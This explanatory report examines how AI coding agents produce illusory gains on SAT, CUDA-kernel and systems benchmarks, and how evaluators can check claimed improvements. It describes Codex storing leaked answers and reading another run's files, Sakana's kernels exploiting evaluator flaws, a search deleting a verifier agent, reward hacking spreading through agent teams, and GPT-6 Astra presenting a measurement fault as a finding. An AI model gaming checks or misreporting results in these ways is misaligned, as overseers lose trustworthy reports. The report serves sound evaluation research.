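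A careless scoring rule can reward guessing. Suppose a program instantly prints "satisfiable" for each of 400 formulas, half of which are satisfiable. If the scoring program didn't check the answers, the guessing program would get a perfect PAR-2 of zero. If the scoring program compared the answers with a list of known results and counted wrong ones as unsolved, the guessing program would still get credit for the 200 satisfiable formulas.

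The rules banned guesses, code written for particular instances, and "unsatisfiable" answers without a proof. In the main run of 70 cycles, 11 solver versions crashed on some instances, four failed the answer or proof checks, and nine were much slower. That is 24 bad versions, compared with 15 bad cycles out of 20 in the trial without the rules. The rules probably helped, but that trial was short and exploratory, and people intervened in the main run. The counts also mix gaming with ordinary programming mistakes, such as crashes, which gain the agent nothing when the checks catch them.

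The rulebase grew during the run, as a program looked for new kinds of failure after each cycle and proposed additions to the list of forbidden patterns. Some of the published scripts search the code for suspicious names, so they would miss the same trick under another name. The checks of assignments and proofs were stronger, and people had written them before the run began.

Yu and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the agents saw PAR-2 from the start, so nobody knows whether withholding it for the first 33 cycles prevented any gaming. The later shift towards satisfiable formulas is not gaming, since those formulas did become faster to solve. The shift is also hard to attribute to PAR-2 alone, because Yu and colleagues say they introduced PAR-2 alongside counts of instances solved within several time limits.

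### What certificates block and what they leave open

A "satisfiable" answer is checked by putting the solver's values into the formula and confirming that every clause is true. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, the solver records the clauses it derived, ending in a contradiction, and a separate program checks each step. If the checking programs are correct, a guess or a wrong answer cannot pass. Yu and colleagues report that no solver version that passed their checks gave a wrong answer on the competition instances.

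The timing of the checks also mattered. In early experiments, Yu and colleagues checked answers only after a full benchmark run, so each mistake wasted at least an hour and a half, and faulty versions distorted the feedback that guided later changes.

A certificate proves that an answer is right but does not show how the solver found it. A program that recognises a competition formula and prints a stored assignment passes the check, because the assignment is correct. SATLUTION had a rule against such code, but the certificate checks could not enforce it. Fresh instances are a better defence, since stored answers to the 2024 formulas would not have helped on new ones in 2025.

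Certificates also contain no information about time or resources, so evaluators have to time the solver externally and decide which steps to include. Green and colleagues found that a solver can write its proof quickly and leave hours of work to the checker. Extra threads can shorten the elapsed time, which is one reason to fix the number of processor cores. Memory needs a limit too, because the agent-written glass-cutting solver produced plans that passed the official check, but many of its runs used too much memory.

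### Answers in the failure report

An evaluator can also give the optimiser too much information. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents a real task from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The task calls for a program that identifies the verses in an error-prone automatic transcript of a recitation, marks where each one begins and ends, and rejects recordings that contain no recitation.

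The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each had three runs of at most 30 experiments or one hour, starting from a program that rejected everything. An agent could edit its own program but not the scoring script. The score to minimise was

$$\text{score} = \text{detection error} + \text{split error} + \text{rejection error}$$

The starting program scored 2.0. In the first experiment, the agents worked on all 258 recordings, with no held-out set. Whenever a program got a recording wrong, the failure report printed the correct verse numbers.

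Both agents read these reports, but used them differently. The instructions did not forbid special cases for individual recordings, but Claude Code declined to write them and stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when its score levelled off. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and wrote 19 to 41 verse numbers into each final program. One of its programs contained a garbled transcript together with its correct answer.

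Askarbekuly and colleagues counted the verse numbers by searching the code for six-digit strings, so the count did not depend on judging the agent's intent. The count may include a few legitimate constants. All six programs used the same general method. After 13 experiments, Codex's scores were only moderately better, at 0.026 to 0.044 compared with 0.062 to 0.088, and most of its final tenfold lead came later.

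For the second experiment, the researchers split the recordings into a development set of 151 and a held-out set of 107. They removed the correct answers from the failure report, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated the runs from one another. The table shows averages over three runs, and lower scores are better.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
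| Second experiment, development recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second experiment, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second experiment, held-out, without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's new programs contained no stored verse numbers. Codex's average on the held-out recordings was worse than Claude Code's only because one of its programs failed to reject a recording without recitation. The held-out set had just two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's score. With rejection errors excluded, Codex did better than Claude Code.

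The same mistake explains most of the difference between the generalization gaps that Askarbekuly and colleagues report, 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code. Without it, Codex's gap falls to about 0.065. Two of the three Codex programs still scored about 0.008 on the development recordings, as low as the programs with stored answers, but 0.087 and 0.079 on the held-out recordings. A very low development score therefore does not show whether a program contains memorised answers.

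The second experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show which of them stopped the memorisation. Removing the answers and adding a held-out set made memorising harder and less useful, which might have been enough without telling the agents anything. Three runs per agent on one task are also weak evidence of how either agent behaves elsewhere.

In an early attempt at the second experiment, Codex used a shared version history to read the logs of earlier runs and Claude Code's unfinished solution. Claude Code had twice saved notes for future runs in its own long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts and isolated new runs more strictly, giving each a fresh copy of the project without its history.

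The work was still useful. The best program from the second experiment scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings (lower is better) and has replaced the app's previous software, which scored 0.760. Askarbekuly and colleagues call this a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old score came from one failed rejection. Without that, the improvement is about threefold. They also chose the best program by its held-out score, which makes the program look slightly better than it is.

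### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known correction of this kind came from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation.

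Sakana confirmed the problem in a statement quoted in the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and the system had found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, repaired the evaluation and promised a revised paper.

Lange, Sun and colleagues ran their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, September 2025). When they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times. If 3.13 is an arithmetic mean, four kernels with a false 80-fold speedup would explain almost the whole difference.

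Some KernelBench tasks were easy to cheat on because their outputs barely changed with the inputs, or were so small that a wrong result fell within the permitted rounding error. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision of the benchmark, lists other common patterns, such as programs that contained a new kernel but never used it, and programs that did no work but passed because of how the evaluator reused memory.

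Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varied the starting values and inputs and measured time in several ways. The best kernels were still up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version. They then tested kernels on input sizes not used in the optimisation. Two kernels for simple operations lost performance, while one for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. The losses look like overfitting to one input size, which is a different problem from the loopholes in KernelBench.

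### When the search can change what the evaluator measures

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied AI-driven search, mostly with OpenEvolve, to 11 computer systems problems, such as scheduling cloud jobs and balancing work between processors. Several results matched or beat published methods at a cost of a few dollars to tens of dollars, but the paper also describes what went wrong.

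The clearest case of gaming came from a team of AI agents that writes software together. A separate program counted failures in the team's work, such as breakdowns in coordination or verification, and the search tried to maximise

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+F}$$

where F is the number of failures. Suppose a team has five failures, three of them in verification. Its score is 1/6, and removing the verification step altogether raises it to 1/3.

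In two versions of the experiment, the search improved how the agents worked together, and the share of programming tasks they completed rose from 40% to 47% in one and 53% in the other. In a third version, the search could also change which agents were on the team. It removed the agent that checked the others' work, and the completion rate fell to 30%. Cheng and colleagues call this reward hacking and conclude that researchers should choose carefully which parts of the code a search may change.

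They also had a language model classify the failures in 420 search records. About a third were programs that failed to run, and roughly half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth or so were flawed algorithms, a category that covers overfitting, gaming, ignored constraints and superficial changes. The model could count only the gaming it recognised, so the true share may be higher.

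Cheng and colleagues recommend testing on more varied workloads to reduce overfitting. In their cloud-scheduling problem, policies developed on a single pattern of machine availability did worse on other patterns. Brooker (2025), commenting on the paper, notes that overfitting to benchmarks has been a problem in systems research for decades. The main scheduling result, an average of 7% more savings than the best published policy, has a related weakness because it was measured on all the recorded workloads, including the 30% used in the search.

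They recommend guarding against gaming by combining measures of correctness, speed and robustness, and by adding tests designed to break a solution. But if correctness is just one part of a weighted score, enough speed can make up for a wrong answer. When Cheng and colleagues optimised a cache program for graphics processors, the evaluator balanced correctness against speed, and the final program was faster but still failed some unusual test cases. SATLUTION avoided this trade-off by measuring speed only after a solver had passed the correctness checks.

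### How to tell gaming from overfitting

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports how often a visible score improves without a real gain. Agents optimised code using public tests, and the researchers also ran it on private tests. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design tasks, the public score rose but the private one did not. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced it by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench experiments, but did not consistently help on ALE-Bench.

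The paper calls all of these cases reward hacking, but some may be ordinary overfitting, which needs a different remedy. Checking whether the gain remains with a repaired evaluator, and whether it remains on new instances of the same kind, can help distinguish the two.

Suppose a new version of Finch appears to be 400 seconds faster than the old one, but the developers find that the evaluator accepts some wrong answers. They repair it, then score both versions again with the original and repaired evaluators, on the development instances and on fresh ones. The table shows the new version's gain in seconds.

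| | Development instances | Fresh instances |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | 400 | 250 |
| Repaired evaluator | 250 | 100 |

Repairing the evaluator reduces the measured gain by 150 seconds in both columns, and moving to fresh instances reduces it by 150 seconds in both rows. The claimed gain therefore consists of 150 seconds from gaming, 150 from overfitting and 100 from real improvement. If the developers had used fresh instances but kept the faulty evaluator, they would have reported a gain of 250 seconds, 2.5 times the real one.

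The false Glucose record looked good on held-out instances but failed as soon as someone checked the answers. The two kernels that lost performance on new input sizes had passed the stricter evaluator, so their losses were due to overfitting.

Memorised answers count as both overfitting and specification gaming. Codex's stored verse numbers were correct for the recordings they came from, so rescoring those programs with a more careful script would change nothing. Fresh recordings should expose the memorisation, but the first experiment had none to test this. By the two questions, this is overfitting. Askarbekuly and colleagues call it specification gaming because it also satisfied the scoring rule without serving its purpose. The feedback had leaked the answers, so fixing the problem meant running the search again without them.

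A repaired evaluator may also have flaws that no one has found yet. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work by typing commands, and found that leading AI models could cheat the checks on 323 tasks (16%) when given only the task description. A new search against a repaired evaluator may find another flaw, so its winner needs to be inspected even if the previous winner passed.

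## How do AI agents differ from the parameter tuners that came before them?

AI agents run the same loop as parameter tuners, but they can write new code, draw on what they learned in training, follow instructions and copy other agents. Most of these differences make illusory progress more likely, and some also allow real improvements that no tuner could find.

### What the search can reach

A tuner chooses among settings that a developer has listed, whereas an agent can write any program. According to Lindauer, SPEAR's 26 parameters allow about 8.34 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and Lingeling's parameters allow 10⁹⁴⁷. A text of just 480 characters, roughly a dozen lines of code, can also be written in about 10⁹⁴⁷ ways, although almost none of them would run.

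The amount of luck in the winner's score depends more on how many candidates a search tests than on how many are possible. SATLUTION tested 70 versions in its main run, while each random search that Schneider and colleagues analysed tried 500 settings. Under the earlier bound of σ√(2 ln N), luck adds at most 2.9 standard errors on average with 70 candidates and 3.5 with 500. Agents therefore have a small advantage when their experiments take so much computation that they run fewer of them than a tuner would.

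A guarantee that covers every possible candidate does depend on the size of the search space, but for large solvers it was already out of reach before agents arrived. Suppose the score is the share of instances solved, and we want every possible setting's measured score to be within five percentage points of its true score with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 9,000 instances for SPEAR and 437,000 for Lingeling. Green and colleagues' whole database of competition formulas has only 31,809.

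The bigger change is in what a candidate can contain. A satisfying assignment for a formula with 10,000 variables takes 10,000 bits to write down. Specifying one of Lingeling's configurations takes only about 3,150 bits, and those bits control heuristics, not the values of individual variables. A program could store assignments for 400 such formulas in half a megabyte. Tuning an ordinary solver carries almost no risk of memorised answers, apart from a lucky random seed, but an agent can write them into the code, as Codex did with verse numbers.

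The same freedom can produce real improvements. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Code write an entire SMT solver with no human-written code. One family of test formulas describes a chain of variables with two routes at each link. Either route makes the two linked variables equal, but the formula also requires the first and last variables in the chain to differ. An ordinary solver may try all 2ⁿ combinations of routes through a chain of n links. When asked to avoid this, the agent added a step that works out which equalities hold on both routes and adds them to the formula. The solver then solved these instances instantly. A tuner could have switched on such a step only if a developer had already written it.

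This step is logically valid for any formula with the same structure, so it is not memorisation. But Janota and Olšák named the benchmark family in their prompt and evaluated the solver on the public library that contains it. With all its preprocessing, the solver finished 7,468 instances, close to the 7,500 finished by Z3, an established solver. Without the preprocessing, it finished 7,355. The preprocessing may help less on formulas from elsewhere than this gain of 113 instances suggests.

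### What the model already knows

A parameter tuner starts with some information about the benchmarks if a developer chose the default settings on similar instances. A language model can start with much more, because its training data may include the instances, their best known solutions and the code of later solvers. Users usually can't find out which of these the training data included.

An open-source MaxSAT project from March 2026 led to a dispute about this. MaxSAT is a variant of SAT in which clauses have weights and the solver tries to minimize the total weight of unsatisfied clauses. The project's page, quoted by Feedbagel, describes an agent that "teaches itself to become the world's top expert on MaxSAT". Claude Code ran solvers on 229 instances from the 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation, a contest for such solvers, and recorded what worked in a shared repository so that other agents could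 build on it. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agents solved 220 instances, beat the contest's best result on five and solved one that had no known solution.

When chaisan presented the project on Hacker News, one reader suspected that the agent had taken techniques from Z3, a solver that had not entered the contest, but dropped the idea after learning that Z3 is not competitive on plain SAT problems. Another reader raised a more serious possibility, that the training data contained later versions of the contest's own solvers. Chaisan agreed that the 2024 solvers were probably all in the training data, and considered the record-breaking solutions the interesting part. But a model that has seen even better solvers could break those records without inventing anything.

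The records are easy to verify by adding up the weights of the unsatisfied clauses, and they are valid whatever the model had memorised. They are much weaker evidence that the agents improved the solvers. One reader noticed that the solver files had hardly changed since the first versions, and that each new run could start from the best solutions so far. Repeated runs of a randomised solver can then look like algorithmic progress. If a solver has a 1% chance per run of beating the record on some instance, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs. Chaisan replied that the gains from restarts soon level off on larger problems. If the chance per run is one in a million, 100 runs do indeed have only about a 0.01% chance of beating the record.

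Giving the best 2024 solver as much total computing time as the agents used, and letting it restart from its own best solutions, would show how much of the gain came from repetition. The final solver also needs a test on unseen instances, as several readers suggested. One of them proposed using a contest held after the model's training data ends and blocking web searches, which would address the problem of the model remembering existing solvers.

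The kind of illusory progress depends on what the model has memorized. A memorized solution to one instance is useless on fresh instances, but a memorized technique still works on them, and someone who only needs a faster solver has no reason to care where it came from. However, the gain may disappear when the result is compared with the solver that already used the technique, and it is poor evidence that agents can go beyond existing work. If the model's training data included the supposedly held-out instances, even a careful final test can be misleading.

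Prior knowledge can also reduce selection noise, because a model that knows which techniques have worked elsewhere should propose fewer bad candidates than a search that changes parameters at random. In Hu and Tang's loops, most of the small models' later proposals were not improvements, so luck played a large part in which ones passed.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Separate tuning runs normally don't affect each other. But agents in a team often read each other's code, notes and scores, so a bad idea can spread from one agent to another.

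*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions always forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and asked agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent was counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

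Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this difference may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on than others. But the effect also appeared when Vaid controlled what the record contained. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 44% of the time with no accepted cheat in the record and 96% with one. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

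Rejecting a bad candidate works much better for tuners than for agents. A parameter setting that fails its comparison usually has no further influence, but other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The agents that then saw this code in the record, almost always labelled "rejected", cheated in 59 of 172 cases.

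Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. This time the code carried no labels. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

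Cheating could carry over to new work. When agents continued in the same conversation to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Handing new problems to fresh agents with short notes may therefore remove most of the effect.

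These rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, where a program can usually pass the tests without cheating. But the results mean agreement within a team is weak evidence. If five agents that share a record all report a gain, they may have found the same improvement or copied the same trick.

### What instructions can change

Users can tell an agent that held-out instances exist, or forbid it to write code for single instances, whereas a tuner responds only to the scoring rule. It is hard to know how much such instructions help, because the experiments with SATLUTION's rules, the Quran app and Bertran and colleagues' aggressive prompts all changed other things too.

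Vaid ran some cleaner comparisons by changing one item in a record that contained an accepted cheat. The table shows the share of agents that cheated. In the first four rows, an agent counts as having cheated if its code passed the faulty test.

| Change to the record | Model | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that the test was known to be faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
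| Note that the test was known to be faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| Note that the test was known to be faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| Header describing the record as information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |
| Line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| No explanation that passing code is accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 81% |

The note about the faulty test roughly halved cheating in two of the models but had much less effect on the third. The small difference from the header could be chance, with 84 agents in each group.

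The timing of a warning also mattered. An honest teammate's warning in the team chat worked well when the cheat had no label, with only 20% of agents cheating. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

Even a neutral description of the scoring may encourage cheating. Among agents with no cheat in view, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read this. The first group worked alone and the second in teams, so this statement may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that improves a solver against a benchmark nearly always has this information, because the score decides which version is kept.

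Agents often ignored the rule against cheating. All of these conditions included the rule, so the experiments can't show how many more agents would have cheated without it.

Another option is to withhold what an agent would need to cheat. In *ENVOPT*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had one agent reorganise the files and tools that a second agent uses, to make the second agent's work cheaper. They hid the graders for the development tasks so that the first agent could not write down answers, and they supplied different tasks at each step. On 200 held-out office tasks, the second agent's costs fell by 73% and its success rate rose from 2% to 17%. Li and colleagues did not run a version with visible graders, so the benefit of hiding them is unknown. Still, the result shows that an agent can make improvements that carry over to new tasks without seeing any grades for its development tasks.

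### Judging its own results

A tuner keeps the setting with the best score without interpreting it. An agent may also decide which experiment to run, when to stop and what a result means. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

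An agent that relies on its first attempts produces fewer candidates, so it is less likely to pick one that scored well by luck. But if it accepts its first result without repeating the experiment, it cannot tell whether luck produced that result. An agent's preference for its own work does most harm when the agent also chooses the winner. In AIRA2 and SATLUTION, separate programs measured the candidates, so this preference had much less influence.

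An agent can also mistake a measurement fault for a finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A tuner can also optimise against a broken measurement, but it does not produce a plausible explanation that makes the fault harder to notice. Unlike a tuner, however, an agent can report a broken test, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

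### Does faster progress on well-specified tasks mean faster research?

Agents do best where a program can check the result, and much of the evidence for AI speeding up AI research comes from such tasks. The most detailed public study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

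Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

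Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits that the finding is limited to well-specified tasks. Such tasks are only part of research, so doubling their speed does not double the speed of a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent writing code and running experiments and 40 spent choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI doubles the speed of the first part, the project takes 70 days and is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

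Models may also be improving more slowly at the other part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's results show a similar gap between benchmarks and real work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own tasks, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index. Benchmark overfitting could also explain part of a rise in such an index, though METR thinks Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

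There is still a good case that METR's figure is informative about research as a whole. Better models come from the whole research process, including the choice of what to try. If human judgment were already a tight bottleneck, faster coding alone should not have doubled the rate of improvement, even on well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that AI could soon drive its own improvement, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

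Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy. But that threshold refers to overall capabilities, so her argument depends on treating results on well-specified tasks as a good guide to results on other tasks. In a securities filing shortly before her post, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

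The published evidence is not enough to determine how far the acceleration extends. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

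## How can someone check whether a claimed improvement is real?

A claimed improvement is probably real if it remains when the scoring is correct, the baseline is equally well tuned, and the test instances are ones nobody used in development. The checks should come in that order, because a test on new instances can mislead if the scoring or the baseline is faulty, and the instances stop being new once someone has acted on the results.

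### Repair and isolate the evaluator

The first step is to check the scoring program, to rule out gaming and faulty measurements. The program should verify every answer and measure time and memory from outside the solver. Fichte and colleagues include a talk on BenchExec, an open-source tool for such measurements. BenchExec uses Linux kernel features to limit a whole group of processes. It therefore still counts a process that detaches itself, whereas the tool runsolver can lose track of it.

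The evaluator also has to keep held-out data away from the agent. Bertran and colleagues left the validation examples out of the agent's workspace instead of relying on instructions, and used a separate program to return only the permitted feedback. Green and colleagues also blocked internet access, because the agent could have found the held-out formulas through a web search. They then audited every agent's record and every solver, found rule violations in seven runs, and repeated those runs.

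Checking mostly takes people's time. The main risk is bugs in the checker, which can also make it reject correct answers. When Green and colleagues ran their specialised solvers on other families, the checker rejected answers for seven combinations of solver and family. Six of these came from a bug in a proof-processing tool. The seventh came from a real fault in a solver, which could lose a minus sign when a clause took up more than 64 kilobytes. If the score comes from a simulator, checking also requires comparing the simulator with the real system, since Cheng and colleagues note that it is hard to build a simulator that is accurate without using many resources.

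### Give the baseline the same budget

The baseline should get as much tuning as the candidate, on the same development instances. Otherwise the gain may only show that the baseline had poor settings, as with the travelling-salesman solver that improved just as much from changing one parameter.

This can double the computing time an experiment needs. Eggensperger and colleagues suggest tuning for at least as long as the solver would take to run on 200 to 1,000 instances with its default settings. For a solver that averages 1,000 seconds per instance, that is about 56 to 278 hours of processor time.

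The baselines for an AI search system should include simpler methods with the same budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, a program that evolves code with language models, with two simple methods on nine problems, at $20 per result. The first method, which makes independent attempts and keeps only the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which lets new attempts build on earlier ones, matched or beat it on six. Without these baselines, ShinkaEvolve's more complicated search could get credit for gains that come from making many attempts.

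The baseline may also need a different form of input. There are several ways to translate a condition such as "exactly two of these variables are true" into clauses. On one of Green and colleagues' benchmarks, the simplest translation produced the fastest specialised solver but the worst results for general-purpose solvers. A comparison using only that translation would exaggerate the specialised solver's advantage.

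A comparison at equal budgets can still mislead if the result depends on the size of the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) finds that the best search strategy changes with the number of model calls on some tasks, so it helps to compare methods at more than one budget.

### Freeze the candidate

Before the held-out test, the developers should choose one candidate using development results alone and stop changing it. Lv and colleagues froze the source code, its configuration, and the commands for building and running it. Freezing the candidate takes almost no effort and prevents anyone from choosing a version by its test result. The safeguard fails if the developers see a disappointing result, change the solver, and test it again on the same instances.

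### Test on new instances, then on new families, then on later instances

The easiest held-out test uses new instances from the same families. It can expose selection noise and stored answers, and it takes little effort if the developers set the instances aside at the start. In a *random split*, they hold out perhaps 20% of all instances at random, so most families appear in both the development and test sets. Hutter and colleagues describe how the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge tested many of its tuned solvers on random splits within a family, so those results are weak evidence of how the solvers perform on other kinds of problem. Random splits can also fail because of duplicates. Lv and colleagues had to exclude travelling-salesman instances that overlapped with their development set.

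A *family split* keeps all instances of a family in the same set. Suppose Finch's 400 instances come from ten families of 40, and each family has a trick that works only on that family. With a random split, the developers can find all ten tricks, which then help on about 80 held-out instances. With a family split, they work on eight families and test on the other two, where none of their tricks helps.

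*Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints* (2023) uses both kinds of split to test programs that predict the best way to turn a problem into clauses. It repeats each kind of split 50 times and tests every program on the same splits. Repetition matters especially for family splits, because one unusual family can dominate a test set.

*SimpleEvol* (2026) illustrates why the second test is useful. Stronger language models generally wrote better flow-shop heuristics when the test used 64 new instances of the same artificial kind used in development. The pattern changed on the Taillard benchmark, an older and more varied collection, possibly because the stronger models made more use of regularities specific to the artificial instances.

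Family labels are imperfect, however. Green and colleagues ran each family's best specialised solver on all the other families, and a family's own solver performed best in only 134 of 189 cases. Some families may be closely related despite their different names. Luck probably explains some of the other 55 cases, because each family's own solver was compared with 188 others, often on a small test set.

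The last test uses instances created after the work ended and after the language model's training data was collected. Of the three tests, only this one rules out the possibility that the model had already seen the instances. Bertran and colleagues recommend such data because they could not fully exclude prior knowledge in their own experiments. Researchers have to wait for new instances, perhaps until the next competition. They also have to run both the old and new versions on them, as in comparisons between competition years.

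### Is a lead of 13 instances enough?

Suppose frozen Finch solves 13 more of 400 held-out instances than its rival Wren. The instances that both solve, or that neither solves, do not help decide which is better. What matters is the number n₊ that only Finch solves and the number n₋ that only Wren solves. If the two solvers are equally good, each of these M = n₊ + n₋ instances is like a fair coin toss. The two-sided *sign test* gives the probability of a result at least this uneven in either direction:

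$$p = 2\,\Pr\left[\text{Bin}\left(M, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \ge n_+\right]$$

Bin(M, ½) is the number of heads in M tosses of a fair coin, and the formula applies when n₊ is larger than n₋. A lead of 13 can give very different results:

| Only Finch solves | Only Wren solves | p for one planned comparison | Upper limit on p for the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 37 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

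When one solver leads another by 13 instances, the strength of the evidence depends on how many instances each solved that the other didn't. A split of 21 to 8 is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, while 50 to 37 could easily be chance. SATLUTION led the 2025 competition winner by 13 of 400 instances, so judging that lead requires the same two counts.

The last column applies if Finch's developers tested three versions on the 400 instances and reported the best. Each version could have got lucky, so the chance that at least one did this well by luck is up to three times as high. The stronger result then no longer meets the usual threshold of 0.05. If the three versions solve almost the same instances, the true chance is closer to the original p. The developers could have avoided the problem by choosing among the versions on development instances and testing only the winner on the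 400.

The sign test also assumes that the instances are independent. Suppose 15 of Finch's 21 gains come from one family, the other six come from six different families, and the eight losses come from eight others. Finch is then ahead in seven families and behind in eight, which is no evidence that it is better on a new kind of problem. Real test sets can be just as lopsided. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), hard random formulas make up 34 of the 100 SAT test instances and about three quarters of the satisfiable ones.

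### How many instances does the test need?

Let Δ be the true gain as a share of all instances, and d the share that only one of the two solvers solves. Each instance contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the solvers, with a variance of roughly d, so the average difference has a standard error of about √(d/n). To detect a gain at the 5% level with 80% probability, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. (It takes 1.96 to reach the threshold and another 0.84 to reach it four times out of five.) This gives

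$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

To detect a true gain of 13 in 400 (3.25 percentage points), the test needs about 540 instances if the solvers differ on 29 of every 400, as in the first row of the table, and about 1,600 if they differ on 87 of every 400. Detecting a gain of one percentage point takes about 5,700 instances even at the lower rate of disagreement, far more than a SAT Competition uses.

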